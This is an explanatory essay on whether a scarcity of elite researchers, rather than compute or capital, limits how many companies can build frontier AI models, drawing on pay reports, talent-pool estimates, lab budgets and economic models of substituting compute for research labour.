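# Does a shortage of top researchers limit who can reach the AI frontier?

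## The claim that researchers are too few, and what would make it true

Frontier AI models are the few most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. They write software, answer questions and do a growing share of research work, and very few companies build them. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the record on the research group Epoch AI's capability index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that AI would probably have "three, maybe four" players, like cloud computing.

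Explanations for why so few companies reach the AI frontier have changed over the years. In 2018, *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* named two barriers to entry in machine learning, training data and a small pool of qualified talent. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) attributed the small number of companies to the combined need for computing power, energy, capital and specialised expertise, and left open whether the number would stay small. In 2025, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital argued in *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* that chips had become abundant and talent was the new bottleneck. The entrepreneur Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), describes access to frontier-scale computing as increasingly scarce. Some of this is real disagreement, but some may be timing, since a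 field can run short of different things in different years.

### The argument in premises

The claim about researchers, set out in full, runs like this:

1. Only a small number of people, N, can lead the building of a frontier model.
2. A lab needs at least some minimum number of them, m.
3. Money, chips, published methods and AI systems cannot stand in for the missing people, and new ones take years to train.
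4. So at most N divided by m labs can work at the frontier at once.

If N is 100 and m is 20, there is room for five labs. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist, repeats an AI technologist's remark that "maybe 100 people in the world" know how to make a state-of-the-art model, and adds that the number has since grown. The 20, however, is invented, and if m were 5, the same 100 people could staff 20 labs.

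How researchers are distributed matters as much as how many there are. If three labs employ 30 each and ten people remain, no fourth lab can form, even though dividing the total by the number each lab needs would allow five labs. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) found that top firms take a rising share of AI hires. This is consistent with such concentration, but AI workers are a far larger group than the people premise 1 is about.

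Among economists, Vipra and Korinek (2023) come closest to making the whole argument, in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*. They observe that demand for people who can build frontier models far exceeds supply, which responds slowly to higher pay because the expertise takes years to acquire. New entrants must therefore hire from the market leaders for at least some roles. Many more engineers can build systems somewhat behind the frontier, so Vipra and Korinek expect a few leaders and intense competition among the firms behind them. But talent is only one of the factors they list, alongside data, computing power and trade secrets. Their main reason for expecting concentration is that a model costs a great deal to train and little to run, which would still be true if researchers were plentiful.

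Premise 1 also assumes that the ability belongs to individuals. Schneier on Security's *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science* (2026) objects that teams do the most consequential scientific work. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes a similar point in *RSI's human factors* (2026): many observers wrote Google off after several star researchers left, although it still had the resources and talent to compete. If Lambert is right that an organisation can matter more than its best individuals, N is the wrong measure, and a company could hire twenty brilliant people and still lack a lab that can compete.

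The claim matters to anyone who worries about an AI race. Vipra and Korinek note that competition can push companies to release products sooner and spend less on safety, and that producers in a concentrated market may take the risks more fully into account. If top researchers are scarce, one could argue for gathering them in a few careful labs, to keep the number of contenders low however much others spend on chips. Vipra and Korinek do not draw that conclusion, and their recommendations include freer movement of talent between firms, which is close to the opposite. Other safety writers base different plans on the same scarcity. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reasons that under an international halt to frontier research, inspectors would have a limited set of people to watch, plausibly thousands or tens of thousands. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively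 Slow the Race?*, a proposal of May 2026, asks researchers to pledge to stop work on capabilities for some months if enough of their peers do the same. Konwinski, by contrast, sees the concentration of chips and talent in a few closed labs as the danger itself. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes that a single project would end racing between Western developers, with unclear effects on racing with China.

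### What building a frontier model takes

A developer first pretrains a model by feeding a neural network an enormous quantity of text and other data and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gradually gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. The developer then trains the model further for particular uses. In fine-tuning, the model learns from smaller, selected sets of examples. In reinforcement learning, human raters or an automatic check score the model's attempts at tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever scored well. All this runs on specialised chips, and the Brookings commentary describes teams managing clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of them, a scale nobody had handled before.

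Compute is the processing capacity that all of this uses. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP), in a model's final training run. Experiment compute is used for the trial runs that come before it. Vipra and Korinek point out that many published cost estimates leave out those trial runs.

The argument about researchers is strongest when applied to trial runs. Scher reports an analysis of the algorithmic innovations in two well-known models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out around half of them with less than the equivalent of eight H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, or about 10²¹ FLOP. That is roughly a thousandth of the compute used in DeepSeek-V3's final run. Developing an idea can therefore take little compute, but finding out whether it holds up takes much more, because many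 ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important innovations bring a different benefit at different scales. Someone has to decide which ideas deserve a large run, and when to commit months of a cluster's time to a final design. For this argument, an elite researcher is someone who can make those decisions, as distinct from the much larger group of competent machine-learning engineers who carry them out.

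Good decisions draw on know-how, the working knowledge of what succeeds and fails in large models, much of it unpublished and learned by doing. Ahmed and Wahed (2020) explain in *The De-democratization of AI* that little of it is in textbooks because researchers still have a limited understanding of why deep learning works. Companies also keep technical details secret. Vipra and Korinek note that OpenAI withheld the size and architecture of GPT-4, and Google did the same for PaLM 2. Because people carry know-how with them, a shortage of it can look like a shortage of researchers. But know-how can spread, since an engineer who changes jobs can teach fifty colleagues a training recipe more easily than judgement.

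Entry means that a new or lagging developer produces a model at the frontier or within some months of it. Getting close to the frontier, reaching it and staying there as the leaders advance are separate achievements, and each may be limited by something different.

### Scarce, necessary and binding

Much of the disagreement about talent and chips comes from confusing the terms "scarce", "necessary" and "binding". A lab might have twelve research teams that can each use 1,000 chips, but only 6,000 chips in total. People who could lead a thirteenth team are scarce, in that there are few of them and they are expensive to hire. Such people are also necessary, because someone has to choose which experiments to run on the chips. But a thirteenth team would have to wait for chips, so chips are the binding constraint, meaning the input whose increase would most improve the lab's chance of success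 if the other inputs stayed fixed. If the lab had 20,000 chips instead, its twelve teams would use 12,000 and leave 8,000 idle. Researchers would then be the binding constraint, because adding a team would help more than adding chips. The lab needs electricity in both cases, but electricity isn't the binding constraint in either.

Real labs are less rigid than this. A team short of chips can think harder about which experiments to run, while a team with plenty can run them all instead of choosing. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution. Two inputs are substitutes if it is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The lab in the example is the extreme case, with an elasticity of zero. A speaker on ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter, said that beating GPT-4 takes "a lot of everything", which describes what is necessary but doesn't identify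 which input limits a lab.

### When high pay is a barrier to entry

Economists would disagree about whether the price of elite researchers keeps new labs out, partly because they define a barrier to entry differently. The United States' note to the OECD's *Roundtable on Barriers to Entry* (2005) gives the two standard definitions. In 1959, Joe Bain defined a barrier as "some source of disadvantage to potential entrants as compared with established firms", and his examples included large capital requirements. In 1968, George Stigler limited the term to costs that a firm must bear to enter an industry but that firms already in it do not.

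Suppose a frontier lab needs 20 elite researchers at $5 million a year each. An entrant must then find $100 million a year before it sells anything. That can count as a barrier to entry on Bain's approach, but not on Stigler's if the incumbents pay $5 million too. Vipra and Korinek point out, however, that people rarely move to a company behind their current employer without a significant pay rise. If the entrant has to offer $7 million each, the extra $40 million a year is a barrier by Stigler's test as well.

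*Barriers to Entry* (Carlton, 2005) discusses an example of Stigler's that closely fits the researcher argument. A government allows only 100 firms into an industry and sells the licences on an open market. Every firm pays the same price and earns a normal return, so there is no barrier to entry by Stigler's definition, yet a 101st firm cannot enter. Elite researchers could work like those licences. Their pay could rise until every lab earned only a normal return, while the number of labs stayed fixed. The comparison fails in one respect, because nobody fixes the number of researchers the way the law fixes the number of licences.

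Carlton thinks the argument over definitions is mostly a distraction, and that the useful question is how quickly entry happens. American merger guidelines at the time generally treated entry as timely only if it came within two years. By that measure, a shortage of researchers is serious if training them takes longer than that, and the same applies to the time it takes to get chips.

### How long compute takes to acquire

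Epoch AI estimated the delays in an analysis with figures up to mid-2025. Lead time here is the time from planning a new model to deploying it.

| What the developer must do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
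| Significantly upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI draws a rule of thumb from these rows that each tenfold increase in investment adds a year, though it says the true effect could be considerably smaller. One exception is xAI's Colossus data centre, which was finished in 122 days.

At the time of the estimate, an entrant could rent, almost at once, enough chips for a training run about the size of DeepSeek-V3's, but money alone would not have let it quickly match a leader's whole stock of compute. OpenAI probably held over $15 billion worth, and its stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. An entrant that set out to build the same amount would have waited two to three years, and at that growth rate OpenAI's stock would by then have been roughly five to ten times larger.

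The dollar figures are dated because the supply of chips has kept growing. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, and that 72% of global compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Nobody trains experienced researchers that quickly. If the supply of chips keeps growing faster than the number of people who can use them well, people should increasingly become the main constraint, unless the leaders' own demand for chips absorbs the increase.

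### What each hypothesis predicts

The rival explanations lead to different expectations about what happens when a developer has one input and lacks another.

| Event | If researchers bind | If compute or capital binds | If know-how binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rich company has chips but few elite researchers | It falls short, however many chips it adds | It reaches the frontier once its data centres run | It lags until it hires insiders or learns by doing |
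| An elite team has few chips | It reaches the frontier anyway | It stays behind | It gets close if its members have just left a leading lab, then slips as their knowledge dates |
| Leading researchers leave a lab | That lab drops back | Little changes | Their new lab gains, and the old one keeps what they taught colleagues |
| A leader publishes its methods | Few new labs reach the frontier | Few new labs reach the frontier | Many followers close in |
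| Chips become much cheaper | Researchers' pay rises and the number of labs holds | More labs enter | Little changes at first |

The table leaves out high pay because high pay is consistent with every column. A lab spending billions on chips will pay a fortune for someone who can get slightly more out of them, even when it is short of chips rather than researchers. Vipra and Korinek write that engineers who improve efficiency save on compute, which raises demand for them.

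The know-how column also depends on the stage of entry. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* distinguishes three ways in which labs with few chips can raise their compute efficiency, the capability they get from a given amount of training compute. They can invent better algorithms and improve their data faster than richer labs do, copy the leaders' innovations, or train on the output of the leaders' models (distillation). Only the first gives them a chance of overtaking the leaders. If entrants mainly lack know-how, there should be many labs some months behind the best one and far fewer level with it. A shortage of chips could produce the same pattern, so the pattern is weak evidence unless we also know what chips the followers have.

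AI systems that do research would provide the clearest test of which explanation is right. Amodei raised the possibility of such systems as the one counter-argument to the forecast of three or four players. If models can build models, he suggested, that ability could spread through the whole economy. Scher expects much of the research work to shift from people to AI within several years. That shift should bring a wave of new labs if researchers are the binding constraint, but if compute is, it should favour the labs that already have the most chips, because automated researchers run on chips too.

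## How many people can build a frontier model, and what their pay shows

In the argument about researchers, the number of possible frontier labs is the number of people who can lead a frontier project divided by the number each lab needs. Nobody has counted either. The best-known figure, "fewer than 1,000", comes from The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (2024), an interview with Naveen Rao, then vice-president of AI at the data company Databricks. The interviewer supplied the number, asking whether fewer than 1,000 researchers were capable of building a new frontier model, and Rao answered "Yeah." The Blaze quotes Rao giving a much lower figure, "only a couple hundred people in the world".

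David Luan, who led research and engineering at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and later ran Amazon's artificial general intelligence lab, gave a more specific estimate. In August 2025 he told the journalist Alex Heath that he would trust probably fewer than 150 people with a giant compute budget (Heath, in *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*). He said another 500 or so would be extremely valuable in a team that already had enough of the 150. This is one man's judgement of his own field, but his 150 are close to what the argument means by elite researchers, because he defines the group by the decisions he would let its members make.

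Other estimates are looser. In May 2025 Reuters reported that its eight sources' estimates ranged from "a few dozen to around a thousand". Mealha (2026), in *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*, wrote of perhaps a few hundred. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has spoken of a "medium-sized handful of people", according to Fortune, but he meant people who could discover the remaining ideas on the way to superintelligence, which is harder than building a model as good as today's best. Most people who give such numbers run labs or recruit for them. They know the field well, but an American executive may well overlook most of the researchers at DeepSeek.

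Rao and Luan also disagree about why the pool is small, and the reason matters more to new labs than the pool's size. Rao compared the search for top researchers to "looking for LeBron James", and said that few humans are capable of the work. He expected growth mainly among the engineers who build and run the infrastructure. Luan thinks the shortage is of experience. He said that some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier, and that newcomers from physics or quantitative finance become useful very fast if they work beside a few people who have learned the lessons of earlier training runs. Labs can enlarge the pool if Luan is right, but it is close to fixed if Rao is. Even if Luan is right, the three or four years he mentioned are longer than the two to three years that Epoch AI allows for building a very large data centre.

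Hiring patterns fit Luan's account somewhat better. Axios reported in *Wizards, not workers, win AI's talent lottery* (2025) that the largest offers go only to the handful of researchers who have already built the biggest models, which suggests that employers pay for experience as well as talent. Labs also recruit from outside the field. Reuters reported that Anthropic had been hiring theoretical physicists, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI described mathematicians on his team who would not have come to AI without its recent progress.

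### From people to labs

Team sizes are even less certain than the size of the pool. Technical reports usually list people who cleaned data or ran tests as authors alongside those who chose the design, so author lists overstate the size of the core team. Company headcounts overstate it further. Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, had about 60 people in May 2025, according to Reuters. It had no product yet, so its headcount shows how many people an experienced founder thought were enough to start with, but is little evidence of how many it takes to build a frontier model.

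Luan would keep the team very small, preferring ten of the best people to a hundred of middling ability, because the work on a model can't be divided into separate parts. In ordinary software, he explained, one person can build the save button while another builds cloud storage, and neither gets in the other's way. But the people who pretrain a model, fine-tune it, run the reinforcement learning and make it run fast all change the same set of weights, and their changes interact unpredictably.

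The table gives the largest number of labs that each combination of pool and team size allows. The pools are Luan's 150, his 150 and 500 combined, Rao's ceiling, and double that ceiling. The team sizes are assumptions, and ten represents Luan's preference.

| People in the pool | Core team of 10 | Core team of 50 | Core team of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 15 labs | 3 labs | none |
| 650 | 65 labs | 13 labs | 3 labs |
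| 1,000 | 100 labs | 20 labs | 5 labs |
| 2,000 | 200 labs | 40 labs | 10 labs |

If 1,000 people can lead frontier work and each lab needs a core team of 50 to 200 of them, there are enough for 5 to 20 labs. Even the lower end is slightly above the "three, maybe four" players that Amodei expects. Getting down to three requires both a small pool and a fairly large team. Some combinations are impossible because several companies build frontier models. If only 150 people can lead such work and three labs are doing it, the labs can't each need more than 50 of them.

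Luan's two groups need to be counted separately because the larger, less celebrated one could run out first. If a lab needs ten of the 150 and fifty of the 500, the 150 could lead fifteen labs, but the 500 could staff only ten. Rao and Luan both expect the wider field to grow, however, so that limit should ease sooner than the limit set by the 150.

If each of the 150 trained one junior colleague to the same level within four years, the pool would double, and so would the number of possible labs, provided that core teams stayed the same size. Clustering would reduce the number of labs. If three leading labs each held 300 of the 1,000 people, the remaining 100 could staff only two more labs with core teams of 50, for a total of five labs instead of twenty.

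If Luan is right that crowded teams work badly, a leading lab's three-hundredth elite researcher adds little and has good reason to leave and lead a project elsewhere. He warned young researchers that they would have little chance to try their own ideas in a lab of 3,000 people. But a rich lab can still keep hiring by running several teams, or hire someone mainly to keep them from a rival.

Many researchers who leave one leading lab join another. Fortune (2026) reported figures from Zeki, a company that tracks AI talent, on researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind over twelve months. Of these, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta, 14% to OpenAI and the other 40% elsewhere. Zeki also found that DeepMind was hiring about two people for every one who left in the third quarter of 2026, down from twelve in the second quarter of 2023. The 2025 ratios were 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to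 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic. If the four labs only hired from each other, their ratios could not all be above one, so they must also be hiring from elsewhere. But Zeki counts a much wider group than Luan's 150, and that group could grow while the number of people at the very top stayed fixed.

Rao himself gave a reason to doubt that the small pool of people he described was keeping companies out. In the same interview, he said that Meta had "basically caught up" with OpenAI and Anthropic despite starting years later, and that xAI had caught up extremely fast. He thought this was because progress had nearly stopped. Models have improved enormously since, so that explanation now looks wrong, but both companies had still found enough people to get close.

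### What AI researchers reported in 2022

One large survey appears to support the claim that talent is the bottleneck. In *Resource Democratization* (2024), Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) report a survey of American AI researchers from the spring and summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. They compiled contact details for 27,172 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and for 3,894 people in industry whose profiles they found through LinkedIn data. They received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones.

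Ninety percent of respondents said that specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to their most significant project of the previous five years, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If the budget of their current project doubled, about half said they would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth said they would first buy compute. Respondents had also rejected or abandoned projects more often because they lacked data or available researchers than because they lacked compute.

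The budget question is more informative than the talent rating. A high rating shows that talent is necessary, which nobody disputes, while what respondents would spend extra money on first comes close to identifying their binding constraint. But respondents were describing their own projects, and 67% of those who completed the survey worked in universities. A robotics professor who needs another programmer faces a different constraint from a company trying to match Anthropic.

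Heavy users of compute were the exception. The more compute people had used, the more they worried about getting enough and the more often they had changed their plans for lack of it. Even these users worked on a small scale by frontier standards. Few respondents had used large amounts, so Gelles and colleagues put everyone above 50,000 GPU-hours into one group. A GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour, so a cluster of 10,000 chips uses 50,000 GPU-hours in five hours. Gelles and colleagues concluded that talent constrains most researchers more than compute does. They accepted that compute was then holding back work on more general models, but saw this as the concern of a small minority. That minority is the relevant group for the question of who can reach the frontier.

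### What labs have offered

Meta's recruiting drive in the summer of 2025 produced the largest figures, and nearly all of them describe offers. Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, as The Washington Post (2025) reported. He was describing a rival that was recruiting his staff, so the number warrants some caution. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) put some of Meta's offers above $100 million for the first year alone, and cited a Wired report of packages worth up to $300 million over four years. Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone called such statements false and said others had "misrepresented" the company's pay packages "all over the place", according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*.

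Sanders and Schneier (2026) cite a reported Meta offer of $250 million over four years to one researcher, who had co-founded a start-up (*Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*). The largest sum is a reported $1.5 billion offered to Andrew Tulloch, who at first turned it down (*Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*).

Reuters' figures from just before Meta's drive are lower and probably more typical, though they also come from unnamed sources. Top OpenAI researchers regularly received over $10 million a year. OpenAI offered a few researchers a $2 million bonus and at least $20 million more in equity to stay after they showed interest in joining Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Google DeepMind had offered some researchers $20 million a year. Top engineers at large technology companies received about $540,000 on average,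 nearly half of it in equity.

None of these sums for star researchers comes from a company filing or a court record. They also mix one-time signing bonuses, four-year packages that depend on the researcher staying and often on the share price, and refused offers, which cost the company nothing. The reports do show that several labs were willing to pay a small number of people tens of millions of dollars a year.

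### How small differences in ability produce large differences in pay

Researchers' pay can exaggerate differences in their ability. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that stars at frontier labs earn over $30 million a year, more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues and several hundred times as much as a postdoctoral researcher on about $50,000. It argues that such gaps would appear even if the stars were only slightly better. Altman, by contrast, once wrote admiringly of "10,000x" engineers and researchers, a play on the Silicon Valley idea that the best programmer does the work of ten.

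The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the superstar effect. It occurs only when one person's work can reach a large market and a larger quantity of slightly worse work is a poor substitute for the best. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds and received most of the attention, since billions of people could watch the same race and nobody can combine two slower sprinters into a faster one. Reach also affects ordinary wages. An American actor at the 90th percentile of pay earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while for truck drivers the ratio is 1.4.

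AI research easily meets the first condition, because a handful of models serve about a billion ChatGPT users. Suppose a lab earns $20 billion a year, and one researcher's decisions would raise its revenue by 1% more than the next-best candidate's would. Hiring that researcher gains the lab an extra $200 million a year, however similar the two candidates are. Rao gave the real example of a programmer from one of his former companies, whose code runs underneath every answer that OpenAI's models produce. Counting the costs further down the line, Rao said, "this one guy saved us $4 billion".

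Higher revenue also helps the leaders outbid newcomers. To a start-up with revenue of $200 million, the same 1% improvement would be worth only $2 million a year. A newcomer must either persuade investors to fund a competing offer based on revenue it does not yet have, or hire the next-best candidate, who costs far less and is nearly as good.

It is harder to tell whether AI research meets the second condition. Epoch AI imagines a lab with enough compute to run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar would get useful insights from three of them, and a "merely very good" researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers would help little, because they would all find the same two insights.

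The superstar's advantage in this example depends on the very good researchers all seeing the same things. If each instead had a one-in-five chance of learning something from any given experiment, independently of the others, two of them would expect insights from 3.6 of the ten experiments, more than the superstar's three. Real researchers must fall somewhere between these cases. Epoch AI acknowledges that they differ from one another and can to some degree coordinate what they work on. The more their judgement overlaps, the harder it is for a lab without stars to match one that has them by hiring more good people. With little overlap, a larger team can make up the difference, at least until Luan's problem of crowding sets in.

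The example also assumes a shortage of compute. If the success rate stays the same, a very good researcher learns as much from fifteen experiments as the superstar does from ten. If each experiment cost $20 million, an invented figure, the superstar would save the lab $100 million, enough to justify a $100 million pay package. Very high pay can therefore reflect the high price of experiments. If compute became cheap enough to test every promising idea, skill at choosing between ideas would be worth less.

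Competition raises pay further. Epoch AI says that automating much of human work could be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year. If labs believe the winner of the AI race will gain that prize, they will see an enormous salary as worth paying for a slightly better chance of winning. Epoch AI thinks this could push pay well above what the work is worth to society, as when high-frequency traders spend heavily to complete a trade a moment sooner.

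Some of the money pays for inside knowledge and management rather than research ability. Top researchers know the results of experiments that a rival has not run and that would be very expensive to repeat. Many also manage teams. Noam Brown, one of OpenAI's best-known researchers, recently described himself as a manager. For an entrant, this knowledge may be worth more than the researchers' talent, but it loses value as methods change or spread.

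Databricks provides a rare public figure for the cost of inexperience. In 2024 the company advertised its DBRX model as the product of a $10 million training run. But its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, later said in Newcomer's *DATABRICKS CEO ALI GHODSI* that the company had spent about $20 million on the cluster, of which only $4 million went on the run that produced the model. The other $16 million or so went on downtime and mistakes. An experienced leader who prevented half that waste would have saved Databricks $8 million. Experience is worth more on larger budgets, since preventing waste equal to a tenth of the cost of a $1 billion cluster would save $100 million. But the money Databricks wasted was less than one year of the package that DeepMind reportedly offered its top researchers, so learning by doing was affordable, at least at that scale.

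Sanders and Schneier reject the idea of the lone star researcher altogether, citing research on how science works. A study covering 1900 to 2011 found that papers by larger collaborations had consistently greater impact, and Nobel laureates now publish with larger teams than they used to. This is good evidence that important work takes many people, but not that those teams would have done as well without their best members. A large team can still depend on one or two people who choose its direction.

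Pay is therefore a poor guide to how many people could do the job. The superstar effect would produce the same salaries with a pool of 5,000 people as with 500, provided that the very best were slightly better than the rest and few enough that labs competed for them. The effect also suggests that a shortage of stars should matter less for getting near the frontier than for leading it, because the third insight may be needed to build the best model in the world but not to stay within some months of it.

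### Staff and compute in lab budgets

Even very large pay packages look small beside the cost of chips. Awesome Capital (2026), a finance blog, reports Epoch AI's estimates of 2025 spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Compute made up between 57% and 70% of spending at each company. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion, including $6.8 billion on compute. Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses, but they were at most the remaining $2.9 billion.

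Compute spending has since grown very fast. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic paid nearly $10 billion for compute and infrastructure, about as much as it had spent on everything in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. At that rate, it would spend close to $40 billion a year. OpenAI had committed to about $50 billion for 2026 (Epoch AI). A lab could employ 100 researchers at $20 million each for $2 billion a year, about 5% of Anthropic's annualised compute bill. Paying one researcher $100 million a year would add 0.25% to that bill.

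Much of this compute serves paying customers and does nothing to build the next model, so the comparison slightly understates how much researchers cost relative to the compute used for development. Z.ai's figures separate the two uses, and compute for research and training alone took 58% of its spending. There too, payroll would have to grow a great deal to approach the cost of compute.

An input can be essential even if it takes up a small share of the budget. An airline spends far less on pilots than on aircraft and fuel, but it cannot fly without them. Still, the budgets show that a company that can already afford frontier-scale compute should also be able to afford elite researchers. If it still cannot staff a lab, either the people it wants won't come for any plausible pay, or it cannot tell which people it needs. Pay could, however, stop a developer with a few hundred million dollars.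 Adept, the start-up that Luan co-founded, raised $450 million in total. When Luan mentioned the sum in 2025, Heath joked that it was now the price of one researcher.

### Researchers go where the chips are

Money is only part of what attracts researchers. Brown told Reuters that OpenAI's offer was not his best financially when he looked for a job in 2023, and that he chose it because the company would put people and compute behind his work. Mok reported for Business Insider that when Aravind Srinivas, the chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, tried to hire a senior researcher from Meta, the researcher replied, "Come back to me when you have 10,000 H100 GPUs". In August 2026, top researchers still listed access to compute among their top priorities, along with influence over what gets built and freedom to follow their own technical approach (Axios' *AI's talent wars have a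 loyalty problem* (2026)).

Luan took most of Adept's technical staff to Amazon in 2024 because he expected each of the main remaining research problems to need a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. He said a start-up without one would have to do something else, such as sell small models to businesses. His team had the researchers but, by his account, would have run short of chips.

This makes the concentration of talent hard to interpret. If researchers gather at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google partly because the chips are there, then a company with neither may attract researchers by buying chips, while a company that hires researchers first may lose them to better-equipped rivals. A correlation between a lab's number of elite researchers and the quality of its models would also reflect differences in compute.

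Researchers can also attract the money for chips. When Murati was raising funds for Thinking Machines in 2025, investors were about to give it a record first funding round because of its team. That money can rent many chips, but it can't guarantee that the team will stay. By August 2026, four of the company's co-founders had left within a year, and the latest was reportedly returning to OpenAI.

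## How far researchers and computing power can replace each other

Leading researchers gather at labs that have many chips, but a new lab often starts with much more of one than the other. A start-up run by well-known researchers may have few chips, while a rich company may have chips but few people who know how to use them. The harm from either shortage depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a lab can replace the input it lacks with the one it has.

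### A formula for research effort

Economists often describe work that needs two inputs with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. For AI research it is:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research effort, which determines how fast a lab improves its algorithms. K is experiment compute and L is research labour. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 1 the formula would require dividing by zero, so economists use its limit, K^γ × L^(1 − γ). *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), an earlier study of compute and scientists, assumes σ = 1 in its main model.

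Suppose two labs have the same number of equally good researchers, but one has a tenth of the other's compute. Both inputs have equal weight (γ = 0.5), and K and L are set to 1 for the lab with more compute. If σ is 2.58, ρ is 0.612, and 0.1 raised to that power is 0.244. The average of 0.244 and 1 is 0.622, and raising that to the power 1/0.612 gives 0.46. The lab with less compute therefore produces 46% as much research effort as the other.

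The table repeats the calculation for other elasticities. The highest and lowest are the two estimates for AI labs by Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* The 0.7 is Oberfield and Raval's estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which Davidson (2025) discusses in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*

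| Elasticity | Research effort with a tenth of the rival's compute | Researchers needed to match the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46% | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 | 32% | 10 times as many |
| 0.7 | 24% | no number is enough |
| Near 0 | 10% | no number is enough |

With equal weights the formula is symmetrical, so the same percentages apply to a lab that has all the chips it wants but a tenth of its rival's researchers. For that lab, the last column gives the extra compute it needs. The elasticity therefore measures how much a shortage of either input hurts, with values near zero being the worst, but it doesn't show which input is short.

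Equal weights are only an illustration. If a lab spends its research budget well and the elasticity is 1, the weight on compute equals compute's share of that budget. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts that share at 59% to 75%. Epoch AI's figures for MiniMax and Z.ai are at the upper end of this range. MiniMax spent $142 million on research and training compute and $48 million on all its staff in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of the year. With a weight of two-thirds on compute and an elasticity of 1, a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute manages 22% of the rival's research effort, while a lab with a tenth of the researchers manages 46%.

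Budgets are a poor guide to which shortage is more damaging if researchers are hard to find. They make compute look like the more damaging one, but a lab that wants 200 researchers and can hire only 50 will have a small payroll for that reason, even though each extra researcher would be worth far more than their pay.

A shortage of chips also hurts in a second way that the formula leaves out, because a lab needs compute for its final training run as well as for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's capability as the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. On that view, a lab with a tenth of a rival's training compute needs algorithms ten times as efficient to match the rival's model. A lab short of researchers has no equivalent handicap in the final run, as long as it can get good algorithms from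 somewhere.

### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

Whitfill and Wu wanted to know whether AI systems doing research could speed up progress without more chips. The elasticity they estimated, which measures how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other, matters just as much to a new lab. They collected 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

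Nobody can observe research effort directly, so they inferred the elasticity from what the labs bought. They assumed that each lab chose the cheapest mix of people and compute for the amount of research it wanted. At the cheapest mix, an extra dollar buys the same amount of research whichever input the lab spends it on. Some algebra then gives:

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

Here w is average pay, r is the price of a unit of compute, and ln is the natural logarithm. If pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee should rise by σ%. Whitfill and Wu gave each lab its own constant so lasting differences between labs would not distort the result.

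Their estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. In other words, when pay doubled relative to the price of compute, the labs used about six times as much compute per employee. That would make researchers and compute strong substitutes.

The second estimate instead starts from the idea that as frontier models grow, experiments may have to grow too before their results can be trusted. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains at high training compute but relatively small ones at low compute. A lab that tested it only at small scale could have underrated it.

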